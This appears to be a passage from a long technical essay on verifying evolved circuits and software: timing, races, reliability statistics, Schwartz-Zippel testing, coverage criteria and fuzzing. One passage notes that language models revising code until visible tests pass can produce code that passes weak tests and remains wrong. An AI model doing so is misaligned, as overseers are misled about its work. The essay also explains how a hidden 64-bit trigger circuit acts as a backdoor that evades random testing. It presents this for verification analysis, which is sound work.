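where t(store) is the time a memory cell takes to send out its value, t(logic) is the longest delay through the gates, and t(setup) is how long the result must be stable before the next cell can store it. With 0.1 nanoseconds each for the first and last terms, the period must be at least 3.4 nanoseconds, or about 294 megahertz. At 400 megahertz the carry has time to pass only 23 positions. The adder would then get most sums right and go wrong on the few with longer carries. A complete test at a low clock speed would not find the problem.

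Digital engineers have an answer to this and to much of what went wrong in Thompson's experiment. They follow rules whose purpose is to make real circuits behave like their logic diagrams:

- A synchronous clock makes the memory cells store values only at fixed moments, after glitches have died away.
- Noise margins absorb small disturbances. In one common 5-volt family of chips, a gate sends at most 0.4 volts for a 0, and the next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0.
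- Timing analysis adds up the worst delays along every path and compares the total with the clock period. It covers all inputs without running any of them.

Gordon and Bentley explain that if a design respects these limits, the manufacturer guarantees that the chip will behave as the logic specifies over a stated range of conditions. The same design then works on any chip of that type. Because of this guarantee, the results of a truth-table test, which checks only the logic, also apply to the hardware. The guarantee also covers a circuit evolved on a forward-only grid and then laid out with ordinary tools, though the circuit can still fail if the chip is defective or someone runs it outside the stated range.

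When an evolved design breaks the rules, its logic diagram no longer predicts what it does, so engineers have to measure its behaviour on each chip and at each temperature where they plan to use it. They also cannot check its parts separately, because a part may depend on neighbours it has no connection to. Kuyucu (2010), in *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development*, found that evolving even digital circuits on real hardware can cause reliability problems, and developed ways to prevent them.

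In return, the search can use everything the chip can physically do. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, although he allowed that a genius might prove him wrong.

### Programs whose result depends on order

Software can have the same timing problem. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor or run at the same time on several. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared number that starts at 0. Each thread reads the number, adds 1 to its own copy and writes the result back. The final value should be 2, but if both threads read 0 before either writes, both write 1 and one addition is lost.

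The two threads, with three steps each, can interleave in 20 orders. The answer is right only in the two orders where one thread finishes before the other begins. In practice, a thread this short usually finishes before the other starts, so the program may give the right answer in thousands of runs and then fail on a busier machine.

This program takes no input, so testing it on "every input" means running it once. A complete test would have to control the order of the steps and try every order. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and three such threads have about 5.6 trillion.

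Programmers also have rules for this, such as using a lock, which makes one thread wait until the other has finished with the shared number. Only the two correct orders are then possible. This works only if every part of the program that touches the number uses the lock, and a test won't reveal a part that doesn't if the threads happen to run in a harmless order.

### When the expected answers are wrong

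An evolved circuit is especially likely to share its oracle's mistakes, because the search uses the oracle to choose between candidates. The truth table of a 4-bit multiplier contains 2,048 output bits. If one of them is wrong, a correct multiplier matches only 2,047 of them, and the search continues until it finds a circuit that reproduces the error.

A misunderstanding can affect far more of the table. The four bits 1111 stand for 15 if the numbers are unsigned, but for −1 in the usual signed format. Multiplying 1111 by itself should therefore give either 225 or 1. The two conventions give different output bits for 175 of the 256 input pairs. They agree on all 64 pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, so checking a few small examples will not reveal that the table follows the wrong convention.

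Some methods avoid truth tables by starting with a working circuit and accepting only changes that preserve its function. Vasicek describes one in which each parent circuit serves as the reference for its offspring, so a mistake in the first circuit passes to all its descendants.

When the oracle is a measuring instrument, a circuit can pass the test without doing what the experimenter wanted. Whitley and colleagues scored their oscillators by counting pulses for one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but an oscilloscope showed that its pulses came at irregular intervals. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* met their target by running at a multiple of the intended frequency, because the measurement could not tell the two frequencies apart. This can happen whenever an instrument takes readings too rarely. At 1,000 readings a second, a wave of 1,100 cycles a second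 gives the same readings as a wave of 100.

For arithmetic, a tester can check the table itself against known rules. Swapping the two numbers should not change the product, but this check cannot detect a wrong entry for 3 × 3, because swapping 3 and 3 gives the same entry. Two other rules determine the whole table: a × 0 = 0, and a × (b + 1) = a × b + a. A short program can confirm that all 256 entries obey them. If the entries are read as unsigned numbers, this proves that the table describes unsigned multiplication. It does not establish that the device needs unsigned multiplication. Formal proofs about software depend on their specifications in the same way.

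## What does a partial test prove?

A partial test proves that a design gives the right answer on the inputs the tester tried. If the tester drew them at random and found no failures, the results also limit how often the design is likely to fail on similar inputs. To conclude anything about every input, the tester has to know something more, such as what kind of function the design computes.

### A circuit that is wrong on one vector

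If a test omits even one input vector, x*, an incorrect circuit can pass it. One such circuit adds gates to a correct circuit, f. A chain of AND gates, with a NOT gate on each input that is 0 in x*, outputs 1 for x* and 0 for every other vector. An XOR gate combines this output with one of f's outputs. XOR with 0 changes nothing, so the new circuit matches f on every vector in the test and passes. At x*, the XOR gate flips a correct output bit.

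For 64 inputs, the addition takes 63 AND gates, at most 64 NOT gates and the XOR gate. It can be built for any vector the tester omits, so a test that omits even one vector cannot certify an arbitrary circuit.

The argument proves that a wrong circuit exists, but not that a search would find it. However, a search does not need to build a detector, because the wrong circuit is often simpler than the right one. If a test of the one-bit adder leaves out 1 + 1, an OR gate passes for the sum and a wire fixed at 0 passes for the carry. A 30-input AND outputs 1 for only one of its 1.07 billion input vectors, so a circuit that always outputs 0 passes a test on all the others.

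Imamura, Foster and Krings (2000) argued in *The test vector problem and limitations to evolving digital circuits* that evolution alone is very unlikely to design a large circuit correctly if it scores candidates on only part of the truth table. Their argument draws on chip manufacturing, where manufacturers test finished chips with small sets of vectors that expose defects, such as a wire stuck at 0. Finding a vector that exposes a given defect is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every circuit. Imamura and colleagues take this as a sign that there is no efficient way to choose a set of vectors that guarantees a correct evolved circuit. Manufacturers also have an easier task, because they have a correct design to compare against and a list of likely defects, whereas an evolved circuit can be wrong in any way.

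Vasicek cites this paper when he rules out partial truth tables for circuits evolved from gates. His own claim is stronger than the paper's, because he warns against leaving out even a single case, but he gives no figure for it. In a 4-bit multiplier, each product has eight output bits, so if the search left the bits of one untested product to chance, only one circuit in 256 would get them all right. The same gates have to produce the other 255 products, so a compact circuit may well do better than chance.

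Partial testing is enough for some tasks. Researchers who evolve image filters score candidates on a sample of inputs and check the best one on others, because a filter can be useful without being exactly right everywhere.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a design fails on a randomly drawn input. If a tester draws N inputs independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with N clean tests:

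(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A design with a failure rate above 3/N would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all N tests, so the tester can put the rate below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/N.

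Random tests are good at finding common faults. A design that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

A design with 64 input bits and one bad vector has a failure rate of 1/2^64, or 5.4 × 10^−20. A trillion random tests, which take 17 minutes at a billion a second, have about a 1 in 18 million chance of finding the fault. If they all pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 × 10^−12, so as many as 55 million vectors could still be bad. Random draws repeat, so a 95 per cent chance of hitting a single bad vector takes about three times as many tests as there are vectors, which is slower than testing every vector once in order.

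One bad vector in 2^64 can matter when many chips are in use. A chip that performs a billion operations a second on random inputs would encounter it once in 585 years on average, but among a million such chips, one would encounter it about every five hours.

### Three billion clean hours

Engineers usually state safety requirements as failures per hour. The best-known requirement, for civil airliners, is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met the requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once.

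If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−rT). By the rule of three, it takes 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that r is below 10^−9. That is 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini come to a similar figure with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. They start with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate. After t0 clean hours, this observer should put the probability of another t clean hours at

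t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next ten. It has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. By the same reasoning, showing that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. Someone who wants to show a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

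Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert the requirement from hours into inputs. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

Suppose a flight-control program receives ten inputs a second and is allowed a 10^−9 probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is 10^−10 per hour, a tenth of the airliner figure, and it means the program can fail on at most about 2.8 × 10^−15 of its inputs. If the program just met this requirement, a test running at normal speed would take 10^10 hours on average to see one failure. That is over a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

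Developers normally fix each bug they find, and a statistical model can extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data on six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six successive versions. They calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs from this program to meet the flight-control requirement, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

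Littlewood and Strigini attribute the slow progress to the order in which bugs are found. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair lowers the failure rate by less. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

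Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing whether shared failures are rare enough for an airliner would again take an impractical number of hours.

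All these figures assume that a test takes about as long as the use it represents. Butler and Finelli accept that this doesn't hold for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. Testing can be sped up even more for a small circuit without memory. Suppose the circuit handles ten inputs a second on an aircraft, and a computer can test a billion a second and check every answer. The rule of three then requires 1.1 × 10^15 tests without a failure, which take about 12 days. Testing a processor can be sped up far less, because each test has to reproduce a long history of inputs.

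Testing can also support less demanding reliability targets. A British nuclear industry guideline, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, never credits safety software with a failure probability below 10^−4 each time it is needed. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in all such cases. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

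### When use does not resemble the test

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, but inputs in real use may follow a different distribution. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate under the test distribution, and the bound becomes 3c/N.

The factor c can be very large. The faulty absolute-value routine described earlier is wrong only for −2,147,483,648, which a random test draws once in 4.3 billion attempts. The statistics language R uses that value to mark a missing whole number. In a data set with 1 per cent of its values missing, the routine would receive it 43 million times as often as in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody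 knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

No value of c is safe against an attacker, because an attacker who knows a bad vector can send it every time. The circuit with a detector and an XOR gate is also a practical backdoor. Whoever adds it chooses a secret 64-bit trigger, and a trillion random tests have a 1 in 18 million chance of setting it off.

The rule of three also assumes that the design was final before the tester drew the inputs. A search that scores candidates on N vectors returns a circuit because it passed those N, so the pass is no longer independent evidence. If the search could have returned any of M circuits, the chance that at least one with a failure rate above p passes N random tests is at most M(1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a weaker bound:

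p ≈ (ln M + 3) / N

For the lists of 2,408 integers that Hrbacek and Sekanina used for 4-bit multipliers, ln M is roughly 10,000. The multiplier has only 256 vectors, so the bound is far above 1 and therefore useless. For a 40-input circuit in the same format, evolved on a billion random vectors, the bound would be about 1 in 100,000.

A tester can avoid this penalty by drawing new inputs after the search ends. Those inputs stay independent only until someone uses the results to improve the design. Language models that revise a program until it passes visible tests create the same problem, and their code can pass weak tests and still be wrong.

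### Functions that a few tests can settle

A small test can be conclusive if the tester knows enough to rule out the circuit with a hidden detector. Polynomials are the classic case. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree (highest power) d or less, agree on at most d numbers, because their difference has at most d roots. If the design and its specification are both known to be such polynomials, agreement on d + 1 different inputs proves that they are equal everywhere.

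For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, a fixed list of tests may need as many as (d + 1)^n entries. Random testing can use far fewer. *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) gives the bound: if a tester draws each variable at random from a finite set S, a polynomial that is not identically zero evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of S.

The proof works through the variables one at a time. Let k be the highest power of the variable x. The expression that multiplies x^k has one variable fewer and a degree of at most d − k, so by the same reasoning it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it is not zero, the remaining polynomial has degree k in x and at most k roots, so the tester picks one with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

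For example, a design that should compute (x + y)^2 might compute x^2 + y^2. The difference is 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. If the tester picks both numbers at random from 0 to 999,999, the chance of missing the error is just under 2 in a million with one test and about 4 in 10^12 with two. For a polynomial with ten variables and degree ten, a fixed list could need 26 billion tests. Three random tests with numbers drawn from a set of a billion have at most a 10^−24 chance of missing an error.

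A wrong design in this class is wrong on almost every input. The conclusion from a partial test therefore covers every input, including one an attacker picks, and the tests do not have to resemble real use.

Testing programs was one of the original reasons for proving the result. Lipton recalls in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2009) that he and Richard DeMillo wrote it up in the 1970s for software engineers, with a slightly weaker bound and no formal lemma, to avoid putting them off. Most people now name it after Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel, who published their versions soon afterwards.

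The lemma requires arithmetic in which a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Ordinary processor arithmetic, which wraps round at 2^32 or 2^64, does not meet this requirement. *Schwartz-Zippel for multilinear polynomials mod N* (2022) gives a counterexample, which is X^32 for 32-bit numbers. Every even X gives a multiple of 2^32, which wraps round to zero, so a design that should compute X^32 but always outputs 0 is right on half of all inputs. Testers can avoid this problem if they can run the same formula modulo a large prime.

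The theory also applies to gates if AND is treated as multiplication and XOR as addition. Every Boolean function is then a polynomial, and a polynomial of degree d that is not always 0 outputs 1 on at least 1 in 2^d input vectors. A low degree would therefore make any error common enough to find. A limit on the degree would exclude a circuit that detects a single 64-bit vector, which has degree 64. But ordinary circuits also have high degrees; the final carry of a 32-bit adder, for example, has degree 33.

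Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, found a similar shortcut for decision tables, which list yes-or-no conditions and give rules for which actions to take. They proved that two tests per table entry are enough to distinguish a table from all others with the same conditions and actions, if every rule has its own set of actions and the table meets a few other requirements. With 30 conditions and 20 rules, that means at most 1,200 tests, instead of the 1.07 billion that exhaustive testing would take.

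The guarantee can fail if rules share actions. Budd and colleagues give two tables, each with four yes-or-no conditions. The first table specifies an action when the first and third answers match, and the second specifies it when the second and fourth match. A set of eight tests detects every small change to the first table, but the second table also passes all eight. The two tables disagree on the other eight possible inputs.

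### Programs that check and correct themselves

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) describes how to test a program as a black box, using a known property of the function it should compute. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method with a program that computes the remainder of x after division by R. The remainder of a sum equals the sum of the two remainders, reduced again by R if necessary. A tester can run the program on two random numbers and on their sum, then check that the three answers fit this rule, without knowing any of the right answers. A program that always returns 0 would also pass, so a further test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder.

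According to Warmbrand, a tester of multiplication modulo R who accepts a one in a million chance of a wrong verdict needs about 17,500 checks of the first kind and 490 of the second, however long the numbers are. These checks pass a program that is wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and reject one that is wrong on at least 1 in 16.

That guarantee is weak on its own, but the corrector makes it useful. To multiply x by y, the corrector splits each number at random into two parts, x1 + x2 and y1 + y2, and runs the program on the four pairs of parts to get their products. Each pair on its own is random, so if the program is wrong on 1 input in 16, all four products are right at least three times out of four. The corrector adds the products, repeats the procedure with new random splits and returns the most common total. After 166 rounds, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a million.

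If the program is wrong for a single pair of numbers, the self-test will almost certainly miss the fault. That hardly matters, because the corrector very rarely sends that pair to the program, even when a user or an attacker asks for that product. Each answer takes 664 multiplications. The method also assumes that the program always returns the same output for the same input, so a multiplier that starts to fail after a billion operations could defeat it.

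Warmbrand lists other functions with suitable rules, including modular exponentiation and the multiplication of integers, matrices and polynomials. An instruction decoder, which translates largely arbitrary codes into control signals, has no comparable rule.

### What a tester can know about a machine's design

Self-testing works as well for a machine-generated multiplier as for a human-designed one, because it assumes nothing about how the program works inside. Polynomial testing requires knowledge of the design itself, and the most dependable way to get that knowledge is to restrict what the search can build. Similarly, if a search can build only comparator networks, the zero-one principle applies to every design it produces.

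If a search combines its inputs using only addition and multiplication, each multiplication at most doubles the highest degree so far, so a formula with k multiplications has degree at most 2^k. With 40 multiplications and a specification of no higher degree, the probability that two random tests modulo a prime near 2^61 both miss an error is below 10^−12. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to formulas that predict the effects of interventions. It uses the number of operations needed to evaluate a candidate formula to bound its degree, then tests the formula at random points.

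Circuits evolved from gates offer nothing similar. A hidden detector for ten inputs takes at most 20 gates, including the XOR gate, so a limit on the number of gates would have to be very tight to exclude one. The ten-input multipliers that Hodan and colleagues evolved had, on average, thousands more gates than they needed.

Knowing who or what wrote a program might also narrow the possibilities. Budd and colleagues assume that a competent programmer wrote it, so it is either correct or close to a correct program. There is no reason to assume this of a program produced by evolutionary search. Language models learn from human code and may make mistakes like those of human programmers, but someone would have to show that for each model and each kind of task.

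A generator can also build a track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. An observer with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 correct designs, the next one still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, assuming it resembles the earlier ones. Complete tests can establish such a record only for small designs, and a large design, such as the processor learned from examples, may fail in ways that a small one cannot.

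## Can coverage criteria and careful test selection stand in for a complete test?

Coverage criteria and careful test selection usually cannot stand in for a complete test. A coverage criterion specifies which parts or conditions of a design the tests must exercise. Even when tests meet the criterion, a part that works on one input can still fail on another. A smaller test can replace a complete one if the tester knows enough about the design, such as which inputs can affect each output.

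### From statements to paths

Suppose an aircraft should sound a warning if it is flying low with its landing gear up, or if the pilot presses a test button. The program evaluates (A and B) or C, where A means "flying low", B means "gear up" and C means "button pressed". The three conditions have eight combinations of values, and the common coverage criteria differ in how many of these a tester has to try.

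| Criterion | What the tests must do | Fewest tests here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | 4 |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | 8 |

One test with just the button pressed runs the statement that sounds the warning. Adding a test with all three conditions false gives branch coverage. Both tests would still pass if the program ignored the altitude and the landing gear.

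These four tests give MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The warning changes within each pair, so each condition can change the warning on its own.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while the full truth table needs 2^n. Of about 20,000 decisions in the software of five airborne systems from the 1990s, 81 per cent had a single condition, but two had at least 36. With 36 conditions, the full table has about 69 billion rows, and MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where running the whole table is impractical.

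The four tests can miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C). This version passes all four tests, which also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty decision, so a coverage tool would report 100 per cent. But the test button now works only when the aircraft is flying low. If the tester had instead shown the effect of C with A false and B true, the four tests would still have achieved full MC/DC and would have exposed the mistake.

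Path coverage requires a test for every path through the program. A program with 30 independent if-statements in a row has about 1.07 billion paths, and a loop with no fixed limit makes the number infinite. Even full path coverage can miss errors. The faulty absolute-value routine described earlier has two paths, one for negative numbers and one for the rest. Testing it on 5 and −5 covers both, but the routine is wrong for −2,147,483,648. A criterion based on the code also cannot require a test of something the programmer forgot to write.

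Chip designers also use functional coverage. From the specification, they list situations that the tests have to produce, such as a full buffer or an interrupt during a division, and a tool counts how often each one occurs. VerCore's jump error appeared only when one specific instruction directly followed another. A processor with 40 instructions has 1,600 ordered pairs, so engineers could list every pair. Listing every sequence of four instructions would take 2.56 million entries. Full functional coverage therefore means that the tests produced every situation people listed, but the list may leave out a situation that triggers an error.

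Looking inside a design can still reveal things that random testing misses. Toggle coverage requires every wire in a circuit to take both values. In the circuit with a hidden 64-bit trigger, the wire from the detector would almost certainly stay at 0 through a trillion random tests, so a toggle report would list it as untoggled. Someone then has to work out what the wire is for, which is harder in an evolved circuit with thousands of unnecessary gates. Researchers have proposed a similar measure, neuron coverage, for neural networks.

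### What aviation rules ask for

Companies that write aircraft software usually follow an industry standard called DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to comply with its rules but does not require it, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A company that chooses the standard should meet every objective for its software's level, which depends on how serious a failure would be.

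*DO-178C Guidance*, from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, lists the coverage required at each level. Level E software has no effect on safety and needs none. Level D needs tests for every requirement. Level C adds full statement coverage, level B adds full decision coverage (the table's branch coverage), and level A, the most critical, adds full MC/DC.

Engineers have to write the tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Engineers who wrote tests from the code instead would be tempted to treat its actual output as correct, and they could not notice a requirement that the code doesn't implement.

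Coverage does not provide a failure rate, so even full MC/DC cannot show that software meets the target of 10^−9 catastrophic failures an hour.

### Smaller tests that can still be complete

A circuit with 32 inputs has 4.3 billion input vectors. If one of its outputs depends on only 12 of the inputs, 4,096 vectors test that output completely. Pseudo-exhaustive testing tests each output this way. A circuit with eight such outputs needs at most 32,768 vectors, and often fewer, because one vector can test several outputs at once.

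Pseudo-exhaustive testing relies on knowing which inputs can affect an output. In a combinational circuit, a program can follow the wires back from the output and list every input it reaches. The list may include inputs that make no difference, which adds tests but does not weaken the result. The tests would still catch a hidden trigger, because its wires would add inputs to the list. The method would not have worked for Thompson's tone detector, where cells with no connection to the output still affected it. It also saves no tests when an output depends on every input, as the final carry of an adder does.

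Combinatorial testing is for designs with many settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four combinations of on and off:

| Test | Settings 1 to 10 (1 = on) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 5 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

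Every setting is off in test 1. Each is on in exactly three of the last five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because two groups of three out of five must overlap. Since the groups differ, there is also a test where only the first setting is on and another where only the second is. The same construction covers every on/off combination for each pair of 126 settings in ten tests.

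These six tests trigger every fault that depends on at most two settings. They would miss a fault that needs settings 1, 2 and 10 all on, because no test has that combination. Thirteen tests are enough to cover every combination of any three settings.

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, studied how many conditions it took to cause real failures. Among software failures that led to recalls of medical devices, 66 per cent depended on a single condition and 97 per cent on at most two. In a web browser, the figures were 29 and 76 per cent. A few of the browser failures took as many as six conditions, and none of the failures in the study took more.

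These data support combinatorial testing for configurable software written by people. They may understate the number of complicated faults, because a failure that needs eight conditions at once could go years without occurring. They do not apply to circuits evolved from gates, which can be wrong on any input that the tests omit.

Bounded exhaustive testing tries every input up to a certain size, on the assumption that a program with a fault will fail on some small input. For a sorting program that only compares items, 52,609 lists cover every possible order of one to seven items, including ties. These tests would find many common mistakes, but some sorting routines use a different method for short lists, so their code for long lists would never run. In 2015, while trying to prove Java's standard sorting routine correct, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues found an error that appeared only in lists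 of at least 67 million items.

### Searching for failures

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects errors. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "or" in place of "and". It then runs the tests on every mutant, and the tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails. The warning program with the misplaced bracket is a mutant that the four MC/DC tests do not detect, and seeing that they missed it would prompt the tester to add a case with A false and C true.

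Some mutants behave like the original program, and no method can recognise all of them automatically. For example, the database engine SQLite uses a short calculation to speed up the search for a table name. A mutant in which this calculation always returns 0 searches more slowly but finds the same table. SQLite's developers mark such places in the code by hand so that the mutation tool skips them.

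A high mutation score shows that the tests detect small changes of the kinds the mutation tool makes. A hidden 64-bit trigger is not a small change, so tests can detect every mutant of a correct circuit and still miss a trigger added to that circuit.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke failures. Early fuzzers generated inputs without feedback from earlier runs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in 2014, records which branches the program takes on each input. It keeps the inputs that cause new behaviour and mutates them to produce more, much as evolutionary circuit design keeps and varies the better circuits.

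This feedback can greatly shorten a search. If a program compares an input with a secret 64-bit value one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, each correct byte leads to a new branch. The fuzzer can find the bytes one after another in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts, instead of searching 1.8 × 10^19 values. If the program compares all 64 bits in one step, the feedback doesn't show which bytes are correct.

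Most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar obvious faults, so a program that returns a wrong number without crashing passes. In property-based testing, the tester provides a better oracle by writing a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. In a sorting example from *The Specification Spectrum*, the tool generates lists of whole numbers and checks that no item in the result is larger than the next.

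A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that the output must be in order, so the tester also needs the other half of Ullrich and Hack's formula, which rules out lost or added values. With both rules, the oracle is complete for sorting, but the inputs are still a sample. Verification tools can sometimes prove such rules for all inputs.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

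Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of the developers' tests, in sizes from 3 to 3,000, with 1,000 subsets of each size. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

Suites with higher coverage detected more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate, and stricter criteria predicted detection no better than statement coverage. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding code that needs more tests but is a poor target.

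Their measure of detection has a weakness, because they assumed that any mutant the developers' full set of tests did not detect was equivalent to the original program. They acknowledged that this overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. In Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, they excluded 35 per cent of the mutants for this reason, although the full set ran only 67 per cent of the statements. Some of the excluded mutants were probably faults in poorly tested code, where extra coverage should help most.

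In the same year, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects with one another and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection. Adding the number of tests to their model did not improve it. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests constant when they assess coverage. Developers who want higher coverage normally write more tests, so comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the effect coverage has in practice.

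Chen and colleagues also used 231 real faults from Java programs, not just mutants. For each fault, they built 100 test sets by adding tests until coverage stopped rising, and another 100 by adding tests until the sets detected every mutant that the available tests could detect. The chance of finding the fault rose with both coverage and mutant detection. The sets built to detect mutants found more faults on average, but they were much larger.

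Coverage is therefore associated with finding faults, and the dispute is about how much it adds beyond the number of tests. No coverage figure in these studies establishes that a program is free of faults.

### SQLite after full coverage

SQLite is a good example because few programs are tested as thoroughly. Its core library has about 156,000 lines of code, and its developers maintain 590 times as much test code. The tests for the core take every machine-code branch in both directions. The developers also report full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which they consider very nearly the same as branch coverage in C.

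Branch coverage and MC/DC are close, but full branch coverage does not guarantee MC/DC in the sense used for aircraft. A C program stops evaluating a decision once the result is determined. For (A and B) or C, three tests are enough to take every branch both ways: one with only A and B true, one with everything false, and one with only A and C true. These tests do not show that B can change the result by itself, which MC/DC requires.

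For a while after AFL came out, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite. Most were internal checks that failed in situations the developers had thought impossible. AFL also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers. Manuel Rigger, a researcher whose fuzzers look specifically for wrong answers, found many more wrong answers, mostly in obscure cases involving conversions between data types. A good number of these were in features not yet released.

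The developers see a tension between coverage testing and fuzzing. A careful programmer may add a check for a situation that should never arise. No test can reach the branch that handles it, so the check lowers coverage. Removing such checks raises coverage but makes the program more vulnerable to the strange inputs that fuzzers generate. The developers keep the checks and mark them so that the coverage tool ignores them. They now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing, and their own fuzzer runs about 500 million cases a day.

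They have kept full coverage too, and call it extremely effective for finding and preventing bugs. Its main benefit is that they can change one part of the program and be confident that the tests will detect if something else breaks. But they say the effort is probably not worthwhile for a typical application.

### Fifty tests for a 64-bit multiplier

Engineers often test corner cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a design accepts. In *Grammatical Evolution of Complex Digital Circuits in SystemVerilog*, Tetteh, Dias and Ryan (2022) used such tests to help evolve adders and multipliers for numbers of 64 bits and more, circuits far larger than exhaustive testing allows. Their program wrote code in a chip-design language by choosing among the rules of a grammar, and other software turned that code into gates, about 33,000 for a 64-bit multiplier.

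There are 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers. The researchers scored each candidate multiplier on 50 of these pairs, including four corner cases and 46 random ones. For adders, they used three corner cases and 47 random pairs, each with and without an incoming carry. All 50 adder runs succeeded, as did 23 of the 50 multiplier runs.

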